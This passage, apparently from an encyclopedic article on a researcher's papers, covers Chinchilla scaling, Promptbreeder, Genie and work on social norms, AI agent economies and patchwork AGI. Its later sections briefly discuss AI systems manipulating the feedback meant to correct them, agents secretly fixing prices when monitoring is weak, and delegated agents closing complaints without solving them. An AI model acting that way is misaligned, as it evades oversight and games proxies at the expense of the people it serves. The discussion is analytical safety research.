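All three approaches suggested that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the computing, the model and its training data should each be roughly three times larger. Their estimates of the actual amounts differed more. For a model with 67 billion parameters, looking up the best runs gave 1.5 trillion tokens, while the formula gave 4.1 trillion. For Gopher's computing budget, estimates of the best model size ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters.

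The team tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. By a standard approximation, training takes 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For each token, the forward pass uses one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass.

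| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| 6 × N × D | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Loss according to the formula | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |

By this estimate, Chinchilla used about 17% more computing than Gopher, although the paper treats the two budgets as equal. In the formula, Chinchilla's smaller size raises the loss by 0.03 and its extra data lowers it by 0.09. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in only four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Running it also took about a quarter of the computing.

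The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla used a slightly different training algorithm and a different way of splitting text into tokens. Its larger training set also made it more likely that some test material had leaked in, so Hoffmann and colleagues gave less weight to tests of plain text prediction. They had only two large models to compare, but these details cannot easily explain differences of 8 and 11 points.

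*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter, but stresses that the rule minimises loss for a given training budget without counting the computing needed to use the model afterwards. Developers now train small models far beyond this ratio because they are cheap to run. According to the 2022 formula, a model with 10 billion parameters could match Chinchilla's loss after about 14 trillion tokens. Training it would take about 1.5 times as much computing as training Chinchilla, but generating each token would take about a seventh as much. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the data used to fit the formula, but it shows why a company with many users would depart from the rule.

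### Promptbreeder

The wording of a prompt can change how well a language model solves a problem. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023), on which Osindero was fourth of five authors, applied an evolutionary method to prompts. The researchers compared it to population-based training, which Fernando had also worked on. In Promptbreeder, the population consists of prompts, and the model's weights never change.

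Each of the 50 members of Promptbreeder's population has two task-prompts, which are instructions for approaching a problem, and a mutation-prompt, which is an instruction for rewriting a task-prompt. Promptbreeder tests each member on 100 random questions from the training set, then pairs the members up and replaces the worse one in each pair with an altered copy of the better one. A typical run lasted 20 to 30 generations.

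In the simplest kind of change, the language model receives the mutation-prompt M followed by the task-prompt P and writes a new one:

P′ = LLM(M + P)

One mutation-prompt asked for a rewording and added, "DON'T use any of the words in the original instruction". The mutation-prompts evolve as well. The model receives a fixed instruction H, "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:", followed by the old mutation-prompt:

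M′ = LLM(H + M)

The method immediately uses the new mutation-prompt to rewrite a task-prompt, and the rewritten task-prompt's score measures whether the new mutation-prompt is an improvement. Promptbreeder chooses at random among nine kinds of change. One shows the model a correct solution and asks what the instruction must have been. Another lists the current prompts from worst to best but tells the model they run from best to worst, which led to more varied suggestions.

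On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, the best evolved prompt scored 83.9% with Google's PaLM 2-L model. OPRO, a rival method that used a single fixed mutation-prompt, had reached 80.2%, and a hand-written prompt asking the model to plan first scored 60.5% with the same model. Current models solve almost all such problems without special prompts.

The winning prompt was the word "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark. For detecting hate speech, evolution produced two long prompts that scored 89%, against 80% for a plain one-line instruction. Removing any of the self-referential steps made results worse in nearly every test, and the largest benefit came from rewording the task at the start.

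Fernando and colleagues presented Promptbreeder as a step towards open-ended learning, in which a system keeps producing new tasks or solutions instead of optimising for one fixed task. Promptbreeder is still some way from that. It can change its prompts and the instructions for rewriting them, but not the benchmark, the instruction H or the evolutionary procedure, which people chose.

### Genie

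Genie generates a simple video game one frame at a time while someone plays it. Models like this normally learn from recordings that include which button the player pressed at each moment. Internet videos rarely include this, so Genie infers the actions from the images alone. Osindero had named this kind of learning without labels as a promising direction in 2015, but their part in the project was small. They are seventeenth of 25 authors and are credited with "technical advice".

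The training data were 6.8 million 16-second clips of two-dimensional platform games, about 30,000 hours in all. To infer the actions, one network receives the frames so far and the next frame, and describes the change between them with one of eight codes. A second network receives only the earlier frames and the code, and is trained to reconstruct the next frame. Eight codes are too few to describe a whole picture, so training pushes them to represent what the earlier frames do not predict, which in a platform game is mostly the player's movement.

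A larger network, the dynamics model, learns to predict the next frame from the earlier ones and the code. After training, the network that inferred the codes is no longer needed. The player supplies a starting picture and chooses a number from 0 to 7, and the dynamics model generates the next frame. The player then chooses another number, and the process continues frame by frame. The player isn't told what each number does, but its effect stays the same from one world to the next, so the player can learn the numbers like the buttons on a new controller.

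Genie worked with starting pictures very different from its training videos, including photographs and children's sketches. A smaller version trained on videos of robot arms learned codes for moving down, up and left. Bruce and colleagues also used Genie's codes to train an agent for CoinRun, a platform game that was almost certainly absent from the training data. They labelled videos of expert play with inferred codes, trained a network to imitate the experts, and matched the codes to buttons using a small set of real button presses. With 200 such examples, the agent scored as well as one trained entirely on the experts' real actions.

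Genie was barely playable as a game. It produced about one frame per second and had a memory of only 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video at the speed of its training clips. Anything off screen for longer could look different when it reappeared.

Robotics researchers have also adopted the idea of inferred actions. *VideoWorld* (2025) describes LAPA, a method that uses them to train robot-control models on videos without action labels. *VideoWorld* itself applies inferred actions to tasks that require longer planning.

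Google DeepMind has continued the Genie line, though Osindero's publication lists contain no paper on the later versions. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced the current model in *Genie 4* on 27 October 2026. It generates worlds in real time, with sound and more realistic physics and human movement. Users can change the scene during play by typing instructions, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026). Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that only selected testers had access at first. Google began opening the model to eligible AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November, according to Rivas and Kumar (2026) in *Genie 4 is now available*.

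### Two recent papers

A July 2025 study that Osindero co-wrote found that language models can be overconfident in their first answer yet lose too much confidence when someone criticises it, and that both tendencies affect whether they change that answer. TRecViT, a video model that combines a recurrent network with a transformer (the architecture behind most large language models), appeared in a journal in 2026. ML Anthology lists Osindero as eleventh of the paper's thirteen authors.

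## Groups of AI agents, social norms and AI safety

Since 2023, Osindero has also co-written papers about how AI systems should behave in society and what could happen when many of them interact. Most of the papers argue for a view or propose a design without testing it. Osindero is the last-named author of the six main ones, and the first author of each is Joel Leibo, Nenad Tomašev or Matija Franklin, all at Google DeepMind. An earlier joint project, Concordia (2023), is a software library for simulating social groups, in which language models play the characters and a "game master" determines the results of their actions.

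### Fitting the norms of different communities

Alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals or values that people want it to have. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) proposed aiming instead for appropriate behaviour, which fits the norms of a particular setting, community and role. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be wrong for a customer-service assistant, even if the same model runs both.

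The theory explains norms through sanctions, which are words or actions that show social approval or disapproval. People pick up habits of approving and disapproving from precedent. When such a habit spreads among strangers, the behaviour it encourages becomes a norm, whether or not that behaviour is beneficial. Some norms are explicit rules, such as laws. Others, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, are hard to put into words, but people largely agree on when someone has broken them. A developer can write the explicit rules into a prompt, but an AI system has to learn the rest from examples and people's reactions.

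Leibo and colleagues thought language models had made this much easier. In 2016, safety researchers worried about a cleaning robot that earns a reward for a tidy room. It might throw away a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers unless its designer spelled out every exception. A language model can already infer that the phone probably belongs to someone, so its user can tell it to behave as a human cleaner would. Leibo and colleagues concluded that modern systems fail because they lose track of their role, not because they ignore side effects. The example shows that a model can learn a norm, but not that it will follow the norm when breaking it would help with the task.

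The second paper, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), argues more fully against a single set of values. Its title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a many-coloured quilt rather than getting a clearer view of some deep truth. The paper disputes what it calls the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on one ethics.

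Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004) is the paper's main example of an approach that depends on the axiom. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should aim for what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had "grown up farther together". Leibo and colleagues compared the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They wanted to find out what AI safety looks like without the axiom.

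They dropped it mainly because some disagreements persist even when people get more education, information and time to think, and because societies function without resolving them. Legislators with opposing values can still pass laws because they follow the legislature's procedures, and people obey court rulings they dislike if they accept the court's authority. An AI system built around one group's values could also provoke resistance from everyone else.

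The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the axiom concerns ideal conditions that nobody has observed. The second doesn't depend on whether the axiom is true, because AI systems have to work among people who disagree now, even if those people would eventually agree.

The paper recommends four design principles:

- **Contextual grounding.** The system should know more about its situation, including who is present, where they are and what role it has. A chatbot that can't tell a library from a casino has to behave as if it were always in the library.
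- **Community customization.** Each community should be able to shape the norms of the AI systems it uses, within limits set by the wider society.
- **Continual adaptation.** The system should keep learning from approval and disapproval, because norms change.
- **Polycentric governance.** Users, app developers, platforms and regulators should share authority over what counts as appropriate.

A single general model could still serve as the base for many specialised ones, with its provider maintaining basic safeguards. Following the first principle reduces privacy, since most of the useful context is personal data. Leibo and colleagues suggested processing this data on the user's own device, among other protections.

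### When local norms are unjust

An AI system that fits perfectly into an unjust community will help to keep it unjust. Leibo and colleagues had conceded much of this in 2024. They wrote that people once considered slavery appropriate, and that norms against political talk can protect an authoritarian regime by hiding how unpopular it is. They also cited research showing that women volunteer for and agree to a disproportionate share of thankless tasks at work. A few paragraphs earlier, they had used some of the same tasks as examples of norms that help everyone.

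Norms also conflict, as in the 2025 paper's example of a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. An AI system that handled the bakery's orders could follow the baker's norms or the couple's, but not both.

Leibo and colleagues replied that their approach is "pragmatism in the face of value pluralism", not relativism. Communities would customise their systems only within wider limits, which no single authority would control. Societies could still enforce fair procedures and condemn extreme acts such as war crimes. Leibo and colleagues defended these rules as tools that particular political systems have developed to let different groups coexist, not as timeless truths. For cases like the bakery, they relied on courts, legislatures and negotiation.

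This answer limits the damage an unjust community could do, but it doesn't explain how to choose the limits. Leibo and colleagues used school desegregation in the US to show that people can follow a rule without agreeing with it. After the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the federal government enforced desegregation on people who opposed it. Their theory can explain how segregation lasted and how force ended it, but it doesn't supply the judgement about justice needed to prefer desegregation. Whoever sets the limits for every community's AI also has to impose some values on all of them, though far fewer than a complete common ethics.

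They also considered AI systems powerful enough to manipulate the feedback meant to correct them. They proposed decentralised feedback that becomes stronger when something tries to manipulate it, though this is more a goal than a method.

### Markets for AI agents

Osindero's papers with Tomašev and Franklin are about groups of AI agents rather than single systems. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes markets in which AI agents trade and coordinate with one another, separated to varying degrees from the human economy. It classifies these economies by origin (designed intentionally or emerging as agents spread) and by permeability (how easily events in the agent economy affect the human one, and vice versa).

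A trial with its own currency and tightly controlled exchanges would be intentional and fairly impermeable. If companies simply release agents that spend real money, the resulting economy will be emergent and highly permeable, and the authors expected this to happen by default. As a warning, they cited the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. Complete separation would not work either, because the agents' work is valuable only if it reaches people. No company or government can set the permeability alone, since it depends on what all of them do.

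The paper also proposed ways to settle conflicts between agents that represent different people. For example, if two personal assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same dates, one could give way in return for payment in an agent currency. It could later spend that currency on something its user cares about more.

For shared resources such as computing power or access to data, Tomašev and colleagues adapted an auction devised by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user's agent starts with the same amount of currency and bids according to how much its user wants each resource. The result is fair if it passes the "envy test", which means no user would prefer another's resources and leftover currency to their own. For example, two agents might start with 100 units each. One buys a night of fast computing for 60 and keeps 40, while the other buys a dataset for 50 and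 keeps 50. The auction passes if neither user would swap their resource and leftover units for the other's.

Equal budgets don't remove every unfair advantage. The paper cited early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, and acknowledged that such agents may also bid more skilfully. People without an agent would have no say. The auction is also in tension with the need for some permeability, because if users can buy extra agent currency with ordinary money, wealthy users will soon have more of it. The authors wanted regulation to keep such exchanges from defeating the currency's purpose.

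They did not run any auctions, but called for supervised pilot schemes, such as managing a university campus's energy grid, a city's delivery vehicles or a farming district's water. Such a pilot could at least measure how much a better agent gains when everyone starts with the same budget.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can do any task people routinely do. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argued in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that this level of ability might first appear in a group of narrower agents working together, none of which has it alone. This is called patchwork AGI. Eric Drexler made a similar argument in 2019 about collections of specialised AI services.

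The paper illustrates the idea with a financial report. Agent A coordinates the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and Agent D writes and runs code to analyse trends. Agent A then combines the results into a financial analysis that none of the agents can produce alone.

Tomašev and colleagues also argued that the most powerful model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses use cheaper ones that are good enough. In their account, this creates demand for specialized agents and for software that sends each job to the right one. Shared communication standards make it easier for agents to find and hire one another. General ability could then build up gradually, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinator.

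This might go unnoticed at first, because developers normally test one system at a time. The paper suggested watching for groups that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects. It also proposed four layers of safeguards: market design, baseline agent safety, monitoring and oversight, and regulatory mechanisms.

Other researchers have developed the idea of governing the group as well as its members. Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, proposed a "governance graph", a public record of the rules that exists outside the agents. Software monitors the agents' behaviour, tracks whether each one is complying and applies penalties. Osmond (2026), in *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn*, summarises the incentive as

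u′ = u − S

where u is what an agent gains from an action, S is the penalty and u′ is what remains. If secretly fixing prices earns an agent 5 and costs it a penalty of 8, it loses 3 overall. This approach avoids having to check every relationship between agents, of which a group of 1,000 has 499,500. However, it works only if the monitoring does. If the software catches half the violations, the average penalty falls to 4 and price-fixing pays again.

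### Losing intent along a chain

Agents that delegate work to other agents also have to pass on what the original person wanted. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about who does a task. These decisions do more than split a job into parts, because they also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability. Intelligent delegation also requires clear roles, boundaries and intent, and a way for the parties to establish trust.

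The paper borrows the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of instructions that someone will carry out without questioning them. For current AI systems, this range covers almost anything that doesn't break a fixed safety rule. When A delegates to B and B to C, each can pass on a slightly distorted request without checking it.

Suppose a manager asks for cheaper customer support that keeps customers happy. Agent A tells Agent B to cut the time spent on each complaint, and B tells Agent C to close complaints faster. C then closes them without solving anything. Every instruction was permissible, but A's instruction to B had already left out the requirement to keep customers happy. Even if each handover independently preserved the intent 95% of the time, a chain of ten would preserve it only about 60% of the time.

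Tomašev and colleagues wanted agents to be able to recognise an ambiguous request and either challenge it or ask a person. They also recommended dividing a task until someone can check each part, for example with an automated test. When agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B would check C's work and send A a signed report, since A may have no direct access to C.

The advice about checking could make the original problem worse. Closed complaints are much easier to count than customer satisfaction is to judge, so a system that prefers easily checked tasks may end up closing complaints without satisfying customers. Somebody still has to compare the final result with the original request. Stopping to ask questions also takes time, and the authors accepted that the full procedure would not be worthwhile for short, simple tasks.

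*AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, March 2026) classifies the ways online content can manipulate or exploit the agents that visit it.

### How the patchwork hypothesis has held up

One premise of the hypothesis has weakened. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could handle only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. By late 2026, the strongest models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so there is less need to divide work among several systems. A single current agent that can search, read documents and run code can also do all four parts of the financial report.

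The economic argument doesn't depend on that limit, but falling prices may weaken it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. If a job costs $1 with a general model and 20 cents with a specialist, using the specialist saves 80 cents. After both prices fall 13-fold, it saves about 6 cents. That may not cover the cost of finding the specialist and checking its work, unless that cost falls just as quickly. Tomašev and colleagues expected specialists to remain slightly cheaper, but a slight saving gives businesses little reason to build large networks of them.

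Groups of agents have begun to do scientific research. Genewein and colleagues give the example of a group that holds "tournaments" between hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. They also mention OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, as something AI can currently achieve only at great expense. The proof shows that AI can do extremely difficult work, but patchwork AGI requires ability across many subjects. People also set up these projects deliberately, whereas Tomašev and colleagues were most concerned about groups that form without anyone planning them.

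Genewein and colleagues list four routes from AGI to superintelligence: scaling up existing methods, finding new ones, AI that improves itself, and groups of agents. Their support for the hypothesis is limited because they start from agents that already have human-level ability, while a patchwork consists of agents that do not. It is also not fully independent, since Franklin and Leibo are among the authors. *Position* (2026), by another group, is closer to the original claim. It argues that dividing tasks among agents with different strengths is a more promising path to AGI than scaling up one model, but its case is mainly theoretical.

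It is also unclear how specialised the agents in today's groups are. Genewein and colleagues describe their specialisation as often superficial, since many groups consist of one general model with different prompts. The gains in such groups come mostly from working in parallel. They consider it an open question how far a group of similar models can become more intelligent than its members.

In a revised version of their paper, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that agents "may be copies or instances of a single base model", but their hypothesis relies on agents with complementary skills and tools. Four copies could still form a patchwork if one had a search tool and another could run code, as in the financial example. Thousands of copies with the same tools, each trying a different approach to one problem, are closer to a single model with much more computing time.

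Tomašev and colleagues expected copies to have fewer conflicting goals, but that would not necessarily make the group safer for the people running it. Copies are likely to share weaknesses, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that relying on too few kinds of agent can make failures spread. If an agent checks work done by its own copy, both may miss the same mistake.
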